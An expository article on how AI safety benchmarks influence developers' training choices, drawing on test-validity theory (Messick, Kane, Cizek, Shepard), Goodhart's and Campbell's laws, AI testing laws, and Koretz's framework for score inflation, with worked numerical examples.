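# How Safety Benchmarks Change the Behavior of the AI Developers They Measure

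## What are safety benchmarks, and how do developers come to adopt them?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a scoring rule for comparing how safely AI models behave. One benchmark may test whether a model refuses to help with a crime, another whether it repeats stereotypes or lies under pressure. Universities, non-profits and companies write them and usually post them online. Many are recent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023.

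Customers, journalists and regulators read benchmark scores, so a developer, meaning an organization that trains a model and answers for its score, has reasons to want a good score. The developer may respond by making the model safer. It may also train toward the benchmark's particular prompts, or put less work into dangers that no popular benchmark covers, and then the score no longer means what it did when the benchmark was new. Schools have the same problem with standardized tests. Researchers in educational measurement have studied it for decades, partly under the name "consequential validity", the part of a test's validity that concerns the effects of interpreting and using its scores.

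### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of a set of prompts, questions or scenarios, called items, and a procedure for scoring a model's responses to them. A grader marks each response, and a formula combines the marks into an aggregate score. The benchmark maker intends this score to measure a construct, which is a quality such as truthfulness or resistance to misuse.

Suppose an item asks the model to write a recruitment post for a group that carries out bombings. The tester sends the prompt and records the response. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that", or a second language model with written instructions. If the model declined, the grader marks a refusal. The tester repeats this for every item in the category and divides the number of refusals by the number of items.

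*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on the AIR 2024 benchmark. The model refused 80.6% of requests involving violence and extremism, 84.8% involving sexual content, 95.1% involving hate or toxicity, and 97.8% involving self-harm. The plain average of the four rates is 89.6%, which a developer could report as the model's refusal rate.

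A good deal disappears in the averaging. A model that refused 89.6% of requests in every category would get the same score, although it would be weaker on self-harm and stronger on extremism. The average also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that the model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that fall in the category. For self-harm this gives 2.2% of 0.05%, or about one query in 100,000. For sexual content it gives 15.2% of 5.93%, or about nine in 1,000, some 800 times as many, though the two refusal rates are only 13 points apart. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula and inputs.)

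Most safety benchmarks also don't measure how severe a harm is. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

### Where a score can enter training

Developers build a language model in stages, and a benchmark can affect the result at each of them by different means.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text. Beforehand, the developer can use benchmark categories to decide which dangerous or toxic documents to remove. Benchmark items can also end up in the text by accident, because developers collect it from the same internet where the items are posted. Researchers call this contamination. A pretraining run is long and expensive, so a developer who sees a bad score at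 the end is more likely to change the next model's pretraining than to repeat the run.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it to imitate sample conversations that show the wanted behavior. People or other models write these conversations. A weakness that a benchmark exposes is easy to address at this stage. If the model wrote too many recruitment posts, staff can add more requests for such posts to the training set, each paired with a refusal.

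In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. This is probably the most direct way for a benchmark to influence a model, because a benchmark already contains the prompts and scoring method that reinforcement learning needs. The developer does not have to copy any items, since it can write new prompts in the same style and reward responses that the benchmark's grader would pass.

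Last, the developer chooses which checkpoint, or saved version from training, to release. A benchmark can influence this choice even if nobody trained the model to do well on it. For example, ten checkpoints might each have a true refusal rate of 90% on prompts like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark has 500 items, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.3 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score around 92%, and a developer that releases it because of that score and reports the result will overstate its refusal rate by about two points.

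Many developers also put filters around the finished model to catch dangerous requests and answers. If a tester runs a benchmark on the whole product instead of the bare model, the score includes the effect of the filters.

Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks are cheap enough that companies may run them regularly throughout development. A framework from the AI company xAI (2026) describes a risk process that covers training phases, various checkpoints, and the periods before and after release. Repeated testing gives a developer many chances to act on a score, though the developer may not do so.

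### Routes to adoption

Developers adopt safety benchmarks most visibly through system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Once several competitors report the same benchmark, a reader will notice if the next company's card omits it. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new models.

Public leaderboards also work through reputation, but someone other than the developer often chooses the test and ranks the results. Companies will pay to rank well. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI tests reasoning ability, however, so the figure is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for a better safety score.

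Customers can ask for a score before they sign a contract, or have a test adapted to their own needs. There is little public evidence on this route to adoption, although two of the five benchmark makers in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had tailored or piloted benchmarks with clients.

A developer can also bind itself by making a benchmark score a condition of release. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI (2025) said it would release a system only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks of misalignment that the threshold was supposed to control. Such criteria are uncommon. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared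 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and singled out only xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

### What the law requires

Law is the newest route to adoption. Three American states and the European Union now have rules related to how the largest developers test their models, but none of the testing provisions specifies a particular benchmark.

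| Instrument | What it requires of testing | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risk under the developer's own published framework; publish summaries of the results | Developer describes how it uses third parties and reports how far they were involved | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | January 2027 |
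| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with summaries in machine-readable form | Annual independent audit of compliance | January 2028 for the framework and the audit |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Run at least state-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | EU rules for these models apply from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

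The state laws share a design. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines this risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers choose their own tests, but when they release a new model they must also publish summaries of their assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

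A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so writing a benchmark threshold into the framework makes a voluntary target enforceable. The developer can later change the threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, but a cautious company may prefer to leave numbers out from the start.

New York follows the same plan. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements. A particular benchmark could enter the law through those requirements, or through the national and international standards that frameworks in all three states must address. Illinois added an audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures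 Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An independent auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and with its own framework, but does not have to score the model.

The European code gives more detail on how developers should test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is optional, and a company may show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. It lists benchmarks as one of several evaluation methods, alongside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations and studies of how much a model helps human users. It also calls for open-ended testing to find behavior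 that nobody thought to look for.

The code explicitly links measurement to training. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. If a model's risk is not acceptable, they must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess it again. The code's examples of mitigations include filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. The code intends developers to respond to measurements in this way. It also includes some protection against training to the test. Signatories may not train on the inputs or outputs of certain outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and the glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one mark of a sound evaluation.

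Benchmark results may determine how much outside scrutiny a model gets under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must use independent evaluators unless they cannot find any after reasonable efforts or the model is already proven comparably safe. A developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" partly through comparable performance on benchmarks, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A good score could therefore exempt a developer from the outside evaluation most likely to reveal that the score was misleading.

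Benchmarks may gain more legal weight. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the AI Act already uses them to help decide which models count as carrying systemic risk, and a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes using safety benchmarks alongside measures of capability in that decision. Existing benchmarks may not suit this purpose. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the EU's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and argue that these benchmarks were not designed for the risks the new rules address.

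### Publication, use and stakes

A benchmark can be well known without being influential, because publication, use and stakes can each occur without the others. Publication means that outsiders can see the items or the scores. Use means that a developer runs the benchmark and consults the result. Stakes are what the developer gains or loses by its score.

A benchmark can be public and ignored; one maker told Li and colleagues that the team had posted its benchmark online and never learned whether anyone used it. A company can also rely on a private test for every release decision without any outsider seeing a score. Even a benchmark that is public, in use and tied to a formal consequence can put little pressure on a developer. xAI's criterion had all three features, but a model that lied on 45% of MASK items would have met it without further training. The pressure a threshold exerts depends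 on how close the developer's models already are to meeting it.

Evidence that a benchmark is popular, or that a law mentions testing, therefore does not show that the benchmark changes any model. The evidence has to cover three questions. The first is whether developers train their models differently than they would have without the measurement. A rising score alone cannot settle this, since models improve for many other reasons. The second is whether attention narrows, so that dangers outside the benchmark get less work than they otherwise would. The third is whether scores change meaning, so that 90% this year stands for a different degree of safety than 90% did when the benchmark was new.

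Whether a benchmark changes a developer's behavior is a separate question from whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. A developer might respond to a poor score by adding refusal training, keep up its other safety work, and improve its model as much as the new score suggests. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, can inflate a score even if no one at the company decided to change anything.

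## Do a test's effects on the people it measures bear on its validity?

Educational researchers mostly agree that someone should study what a test does to the schools that use it, but they disagree about whether the findings should count when judging the test's validity. For safety benchmarks, the answer affects who has to look for harmful effects on developers, and whether a benchmark maker can call a benchmark valid before anyone has looked for them.

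### Messick's theory of validity

Psychologists traditionally divided validity into three kinds. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores tracked an outside result such as job performance, and construct validity if the scores reflected an underlying quality such as intelligence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick called this view fragmented and proposed a single concept of validity instead.

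Messick treats validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test's scores and the actions people take because of it, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. If a model declines 95% of a benchmark's requests for bomb-making instructions, the score is good evidence that the model usually declines when someone asks plainly, but much weaker evidence that it is safe for teenagers.

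Messick sorted the relevant evidence into six aspects. The right-hand column applies each one to a benchmark that counts refusals.

| Aspect | Evidence that Messick asks for | Question for a refusal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts | Do the requests cover the main ways people seek dangerous help? |
| Substantive | Test takers really use the mental processes that the theory assumes | Does the model respond to the danger in a request, or to a keyword? |
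| Structural | The scoring rule matches the structure of the construct | Should good answers about fraud make up for bad ones about explosives? |
| Generalizability | Scores hold across tasks, settings and groups | Would the refusal rate be similar in other languages? |
| External | Scores correlate with other measures of the construct, and less with measures of different qualities | Do models with high scores also hold up when experts try to misuse them? |
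| Consequential | The intended and unintended effects of using the scores | What do developers do differently because of the score? |

Messick did not want the last row treated as a separate type of validity, because he thought a test's effects help determine what its scores mean. The name "consequential validity" still became common.

He also described two basic faults in tests. Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the construct. A benchmark of harmlessness would have this fault if every item were a single blunt request, because a model can also do harm by encouraging a user's delusions across a hundred messages. Many benchmarks also have this fault because they ignore how severe a harm is.

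Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam uses such difficult prose that poor readers miss questions they could otherwise answer. A safety benchmark has the same problem if its grader searches for "I can't help with that" and fails a model that declines in other words. It can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's example of a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know well. Contamination can make a benchmark too easy in the same way, since a model may have learned the approved response to an item without becoming safer on other requests.

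Messick held that bad effects count against a test's validity only if they come from something the test leaves out or something irrelevant that affects the score. Suppose a benchmark correctly shows that a start-up's model helps with fraud, and the start-up loses its customers. That loss is no evidence against the benchmark. It would be if the customers had left because the grader overlooked the model's politely worded refusals. Messick's discussion of harm concentrates on people who score lower than they deserve. With safety benchmarks, the more dangerous error is usually an undeserved high score, which is more likely to hurt the model's users than its developer.

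### Washback and the need to demonstrate it

Researchers in language testing call a test's effect on teaching and learning "washback". It occurs when a school drops conversation practice because the exam covers only grammar. It also occurs when a developer rewrites its refusal training after a poor benchmark score and would not have done so otherwise.

Some writers wanted to judge a test's validity by whether its washback, or effect on teaching, was good. Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, rejected this because too many other things influence teaching. A skilled teacher may teach well in spite of a bad exam. He proposed examining the properties of a test that are likely to produce good washback, which are authenticity and directness. An authentic test leaves out little that matters in the real task, and a direct test lets little besides the skill affect the score.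 An effect on teaching is then evidence about validity when researchers can trace it to properties of the test.

For example, developers might start training models to refuse any request that contains the word "poison", including requests from worried parents, because every benchmark item with that word is dangerous. That effect would come from the choice of items, so it would count against the benchmark. If a developer cuts its safety team in the same year because it has run out of money, any resulting harm is not evidence about the benchmark.

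Researchers also have to establish that a test has an effect before they can trace it. In "Does Washback Exist?" (1993), Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall objected that people asserted washback much more often than they demonstrated it. They split the idea into separate hypotheses, which *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* reprints. A test might influence what teachers teach, how they teach it, how fast and in what order, how deeply, or what attitude they take to the work. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Alderson (1998) wrote that empirical studies had found a more complex picture than the popular claim that tests of real communication lead to more communicative teaching.

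The same caution applies to developers. A benchmark could change the prompts a company trains on without changing its methods, change how staff talk about safety without changing the model, or have no effect. The industry participants whom Li and colleagues interviewed said they evaluated safety with red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. The participants were few and came mainly from the researchers' own networks and social media, so the study is a poor guide to how the largest developers work.

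### Are consequences part of validity?

Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 requests for help with making chemical weapons. Chemists have checked the grading, and even as models improve, the refusal rate accurately predicts how often a model refuses such requests from real users. Customers begin to compare models by this score, so developers move staff to work on weapons refusals instead of conversations with suicidal users, which no popular benchmark covers. Models get worse at those conversations. The scores are still accurate, but does this harm make the benchmark less valid?

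W. James Popham, William Mehrens and Gregory Cizek think that a test's consequences matter but would say they don't bear on its validity. Popham titled a 1997 article on consequential validity "Right Concern, Wrong Concept". Mehrens compared a test to a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether a high reading is an accurate sign of cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps the patient.

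Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), develops the argument furthest. He separates what scores mean from whether to use them for a given purpose, and points out that evidence on one cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. If a compulsory biology exam causes more students to leave school, that may be a reason to drop the exam, but it has no bearing on whether the exam measures knowledge of biology. Cizek would examine consequences under "justification", together with costs, alternatives and fairness. He adds that nobody has produced the integrated judgment of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for.

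This works well for the chemical-weapons benchmark as long as people read the score as a rate of refusing chemical-weapons requests. The benchmark maker could replace all 500 items with better ones without helping suicidal users. The remedy is for customers to stop choosing models by one number. Calling the benchmark invalid could also lead people to ignore accurate information about a serious danger.

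Cizek allows a rare exception, when the results of using a test reveal a mistake in what it measures. His example comes from the psychologist Robert Guion, who described an experiment on how fast men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to the workers that men, who have longer arms on average, were too cramped to move quickly. Their higher failure rate showed that the test of packing speed also measured arm length.

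The exception is probably not rare for safety benchmarks. A developer that acts on a benchmark score trains another model and runs the same benchmark on it, so its response to one score can change what the next one means. Treating one patient for cancer, by contrast, doesn't change what a blood test means for the next patient. Before the chemical-weapons benchmark became popular, developers that were careful about weapons may also have been careful about suicidal users, which would have made the score a fair clue to a model's general safety. Once developers move staff from work on suicidal users to work on weapons, the score becomes a weaker clue, and a higher score could even go with worse general safety. The score still measures weapons refusals, but the developers' response has weakened the case for interpreting it more broadly. Cizek would have to count this as evidence about what the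 score means.

In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) defends the broader definition. She argues that test designers begin with a purpose, so it makes little sense to ignore that purpose when judging the test. For instance, a test that places students in courses has to be most precise near the cut-off score, while a test that compares school systems has to be fair to different curricula. The main American professional standards for testing, published in 2014, define validity in terms of score interpretations for proposed uses, which supports her view.

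Shepard's strongest example is *Larry P. v. Riles*. In 1972 a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in separate classes for pupils then labeled "educable mentally retarded". Shepard writes that the tests might have been valid measures of intelligence for some other purpose, but they were not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from a regular class. She also thinks it is misleading to tell courts and parents that a test is valid while privately using the word in a narrower sense, because they take it to mean that the test is adequate for its purpose.

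Shepard is equally critical of a definition by Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004), under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. She replies that prior practice on similar questions can also cause differences in scores, and that anyone assessing validity should find out how much. The same applies to a model trained on imitations of benchmark items.

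On Shepard's view, the chemical-weapons benchmark is valid for choosing a model that will refuse to help with chemical weapons, but not for choosing the safest chatbot for the general public. The harm to suicidal users is part of the evidence against that second use. *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests* makes the related argument that when officials use a test to drive policy, its validity depends on whether it achieves the policy's aims. By that standard, if the maker published the benchmark to make chatbots safer overall, the benchmark has failed even though every score is correct.

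One objection is that this asks too much of benchmark makers, who cannot follow every use of a score, let alone see which projects a developer has dropped. Shepard answers with a method from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Researchers list the claims that must be true for a use of the scores to make sense in an interpretive argument, and gather the evidence for those claims in a validity argument. They can then concentrate on the claims that are most important and most doubtful.

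Kane gives the example of an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial course. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test represents the necessary skills, and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes that high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. If they would, there would be no reason to sort students by score. Even if the test measures algebra accurately, either assumption about the remedial course could be false, and using the test for placement would then be unjustified.

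Shepard argues that researchers don't have to guess at every possible side effect, because tests of the same type tend to have similar ones. Studies of schools have found that high-stakes tests shift teaching time toward tested subjects and exercises that imitate the test's format, so anyone who introduces a new high-stakes test should check for both effects. She accepts that complete validations are uncommon, but expects them to come from research programs rather than single papers.

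The two sides agree about more of the chemical-weapons case than you would expect from their definitions. Both would want someone to find out what happened to suicidal users, and both should accept that a test is less valid when developers' responses make its scores misleading. They disagree about whether a test is less valid when those responses leave the score accurate but do harm elsewhere, and about whether a benchmark maker may call a test "valid" before anyone has checked for such responses.

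The broader definition seems the better working rule for safety benchmarks, mainly because research on a test's consequences tends not to happen when nobody is responsible for it. *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, lists consequential validity among the validity concepts that test developers use least and calls such research unexpectedly scarce. Cizek himself says that methods for justifying a test's use are much less developed than methods for establishing what its scores mean. A benchmark maker can keep the research manageable by stating which uses the benchmark is and is not for.

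### How AI researchers have used the idea

AI researchers have adopted the vocabulary of validity but have done little to measure the consequences of tests. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list consequential validity as one of five forms, alongside content, criterion, construct and external validity. Unlike Messick, they do not place the other forms under construct validity. They start from the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. High accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, can support a claim about similar questions with fairly little extra evidence, but a claim about general reasoning requires much more.

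Under consequential validity, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether emphasizing olympiad mathematics could narrow AI research and lead researchers to overlook other reasoning skills. This is a question about washback. They name unintended incentives and gaming as risks, and suggest looking for them with social impact audits and feedback from the people affected. But their discussion of consequences is brief and hypothetical. They warn that someone might replace human workers with unsuitable technology because of a high GPQA score, but give no data on how employers or developers have responded to such scores.

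*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. About 22% of the articles did not define what they measured, and 48% of the definitions in the others were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had no agreed definition. Benchmarks of alignment, which made up 8% of the sample, often had this problem with terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 21% of the benchmarks required at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, which may make them harder for reasons unrelated to what they measure. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer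 review.

The review's categories include content, predictive, convergent and discriminant validity, but not consequences, although it cites Messick's article "Test Validity: A Matter of Consequence". Bean and colleagues come closest to the subject in their advice on contamination. They argue that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and that over time those techniques become specially suited to it. The effect resembles contamination even if nobody has trained on the benchmark's items. They offer this as a reason for caution and did not measure it in the 445 benchmarks.

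More recent work has mostly continued to study how scores relate to one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks, checking whether scores on tests meant to measure similar qualities correlate more with one another than with scores on tests of different qualities. Such correlations can show that a benchmark is badly named, but not why a developer trained a model as it did. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), research that explicitly assesses the validity of AI benchmarks is still limited.

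The interviews by Li and colleagues address consequences more directly. One participant thought that companies often develop and publicize safety benchmarks for public relations, and another feared that the results give developers a false sense of safety. Both are testable claims about the effects of benchmarks, but the study only collected opinions.

### A validity argument for a safety benchmark

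Kane's method can show what such a test would have to cover. Suppose that a developer will release a chatbot only if it refuses at least 95% of the 500 requests in the chemical-weapons benchmark. For this to be a sensible rule, six claims have to hold:

1. The grader is right about individual responses, so a response marked as a refusal gives no useful help.
2. The total combines the marks sensibly, so that two models with the same score are about equally dangerous in this respect.
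3. The 500 items are a fair sample, and the model would get a similar score on other requests of the same kind.
4. The model treats real users as it treats the tester, including users who disguise a request or keep asking.
5. The threshold leads to better decisions. Models above 95% are safe enough to release as far as chemical weapons are concerned, and holding back and retraining the others makes them safer.
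6. Developers' responses to the benchmark will not break the link between score and safety. The other five claims stay true of models whose developers have worked to raise the score, and that work does not create dangers elsewhere that outweigh the benefit.

Claim 2 fills a gap that Messick noticed in Kane's algebra example. A simple total lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, and Kane did not address whether it should. Similarly, a chatbot can meet the 95% threshold with 25 failures, but if all 25 are instructions for making nerve agents, it may be far more dangerous than one that failed on 25 minor requests.

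A benchmark maker can gather much of the evidence for claims 1 to 4 before publication, by having chemists review the grading, writing a second set of items, and comparing the results with skilled testers' attempts to misuse the models. Evidence for claim 6 has to come later, because developers cannot respond to a benchmark they have not seen. That evidence also goes out of date whenever they train new models.

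For example, a developer might train its next chatbot on close imitations of the published requests, a form of coaching. The refusal rate could rise from 80% to 96% on the benchmark but only to 85% on new requests, and claim 3 would no longer be true of that chatbot. The benchmark maker could discover this by writing new requests. If the developer had instead achieved the improvement by reallocating staff from work on other dangers, new chemical-weapons requests would not reveal the reallocation. Someone would have to test the chatbot for those dangers or get the developer to disclose what work it had given up.

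## How can preparation raise a score more than the quality it stands for?

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise faster than its safety. Two sayings, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, predict a similar gap for any measurement that people have a reason to influence.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to damage the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These confessions made the department look better, and the courts were most lenient with the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

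Central banks had tried to steer the economy by setting targets for the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), that the statistical relationships behind this policy broke down in the 1970s. The oil shock and high inflation could explain some of that, but the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in 1975, he joked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people now quote a version popularized by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

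Goodhart's law is about how well a measure tracks what it stands for. Suppose a model's refusal rate on a benchmark used to predict how rarely it helped real criminals, but stopped predicting this after developers began to train for refusals. Goodhart's law would apply even if every developer acted in good faith and every model became safer. Campbell's law also covers harm to the work being measured, such as when a developer stops looking for unfamiliar dangers because finding them doesn't raise the score.

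Neither law explains how this happens, so a benchmark maker who believes both still can't tell which scores are too high, by how much, or whether new items would help. The laws also don't show that judging people by scores is a mistake. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that a testing program can do a great deal of good on balance even if it distorts some of what it measures.

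### Elements and weights

Research on American schools gives a fuller account. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) presents a framework for separating real gains in test scores from inflated ones, and Koretz and Béguin restate it with formulas.

In this framework, a test is a collection of performance elements, a deliberately loose term for any aspect of performance that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. On a multiple-choice algebra test, solving linear equations is one element and ruling out wrong answers is another. For a safety benchmark, the elements might include refusing requests for explosives, keeping personal data private, and wording a refusal the way the grader expects.

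Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes a little and everything else stays the same. If the score ζ is some function of performance on the elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the test weight of element *i* is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

If a benchmark averages two equally large categories, each has a test weight of 0.5, so a 10-point gain in one raises the score by 5 points. If the benchmark maker reported only each model's worst category, that category would have a weight of 1 and the other 0. A developer then could not raise its score by improving the category its model already did best in.

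An element also has an inference weight, which is how important it is to the conclusion. People seldom state these weights, which Koretz and Béguin say are hard to express mathematically. The weights can also differ between two readers of the same score. A bank that wants a customer-service chatbot may care mostly about fraud, while a parent may care mostly about self-harm.

The two kinds of weight together divide the elements into three sets:

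- **Tested elements** matter to the conclusion and appear in the test, though perhaps with the wrong weight. Koretz and Béguin mention a state test that gave coordinate geometry far too much weight because its algebra items kept using it incidentally.
- **Omitted elements** matter to the conclusion but have a test weight of zero. A benchmark made up of single requests omits everything a model does in long conversations.
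- **Irrelevant elements** affect the score but have an inference weight of zero. A test writer may happen to draw only graphs that slope upward, for example, and pupils who have practiced on upward slopes will then do better for no good reason.

A test of any broad subject has to omit most of it. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) illustrates this with a vocabulary test whose 40 words stand in for all the others. Covering every topic on an official list does not remove the problem, because each topic can take many forms. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues for this reason that matching a test to a curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. A safety benchmark could likewise have items for every category in a developer's usage policy and still omit most of the ways in which people ask for harmful help.

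When little depends on the score, a small sample works well, because people who know the 40 words usually know many others. But an applicant who got the list in advance could learn all 40 and score 100% while adding at most 40 words to their vocabulary. The American test designer E. F. Lindquist warned in 1951 that widespread use of a test would weaken its correlation with the wider goal, because teachers would come to treat the tested behavior as the real objective (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*).

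### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Reallocation means moving effort from what a test omits to what it samples. A mathematics teacher might drop a topic that never comes up and spend the time on one that always does. Koretz notes that this can be an improvement if the second topic is more important. It inflates scores when the neglected material matters to the conclusion people draw from them. Taking time from art lessons to teach more mathematics doesn't inflate mathematics scores, because nobody reads those scores as evidence about art. Similarly, the staff moves in the earlier chemical-weapons example inflate the score only for customers who read it as a measure of general safety.

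Coaching means preparing for details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. Koretz and Béguin give an example from a preparation book for the tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts. The book said that questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has memorized these ratios can answer 10 for the long side of a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8, without knowing that the squares of the short sides add up to the square of the long one.

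The book also told pupils that the exam often tested the "third side rule", that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. This is real geometry, but the exam could just as easily have tested many other facts about triangles. A pupil who drills only that rule will seem better at geometry than he is, so Koretz and Béguin count this as coaching too. They admit that the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague. Coaching is occasionally useful, for instance when a format is so odd that pupils who know the subject would otherwise fail.

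Cheating raises a score even if pupils haven't learned the subject. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to get a better performance rating. Schools can also inflate scores by manipulating which pupils take a test, according to Koretz and Béguin.

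Reallocation and coaching distort scores at different levels. After pure reallocation, the result for each tested element is still accurate. A class that spent the whole spring on fractions may be as good at fractions as its marks suggest, but those marks don't represent its mathematics as a whole. Coaching makes the result for the element itself wrong. The class that memorized ratios gets credit for a theorem it doesn't understand, and the error carries over into the total.

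### A worked example

Suppose safety has five equally important elements: refusing to help with weapons, refusing to help with fraud, telling the truth, protecting personal information, and responding well to suicidal users. Each element has an inference weight of 0.2. The benchmark tests only weapons and fraud, so the test weights are 0.5 for each of those and 0 for the other three. If a model performs at 60 out of 100 on every element, its score and its true safety both start at 60.

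The developer then trains a new version that scores 90 on both weapons and fraud. The table lists three ways this could have happened.

| What changed in the model | Gain in score | Gain in safety | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and fraud really rose to 90, and the other elements stayed at 60 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Weapons and fraud really rose to 90, but the other elements slipped to 55 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
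| The other elements stayed at 60, but 20 points of the gain on both weapons and fraud depend on item style | 30 | 4 | 26 |

In the top row, the average of the five elements rises from 60 to (90 + 90 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 72. In the middle row, it rises to 69. In the bottom row, weapons and fraud have really risen only to 70, because the model would lose the other 20 points if requests were worded differently. The average there is 64.

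When score and safety are both weighted averages, inflation is the sum of each element's change multiplied by (test weight − inference weight). In the top row, weapons and fraud each contribute (0.5 − 0.2) × 30 = 9 points. The slippage in the middle row adds 1 point for each of the three omitted elements. In the bottom row, the genuine gains contribute 3 points each, and all 20 points from item style count as inflation because style has no inference weight.

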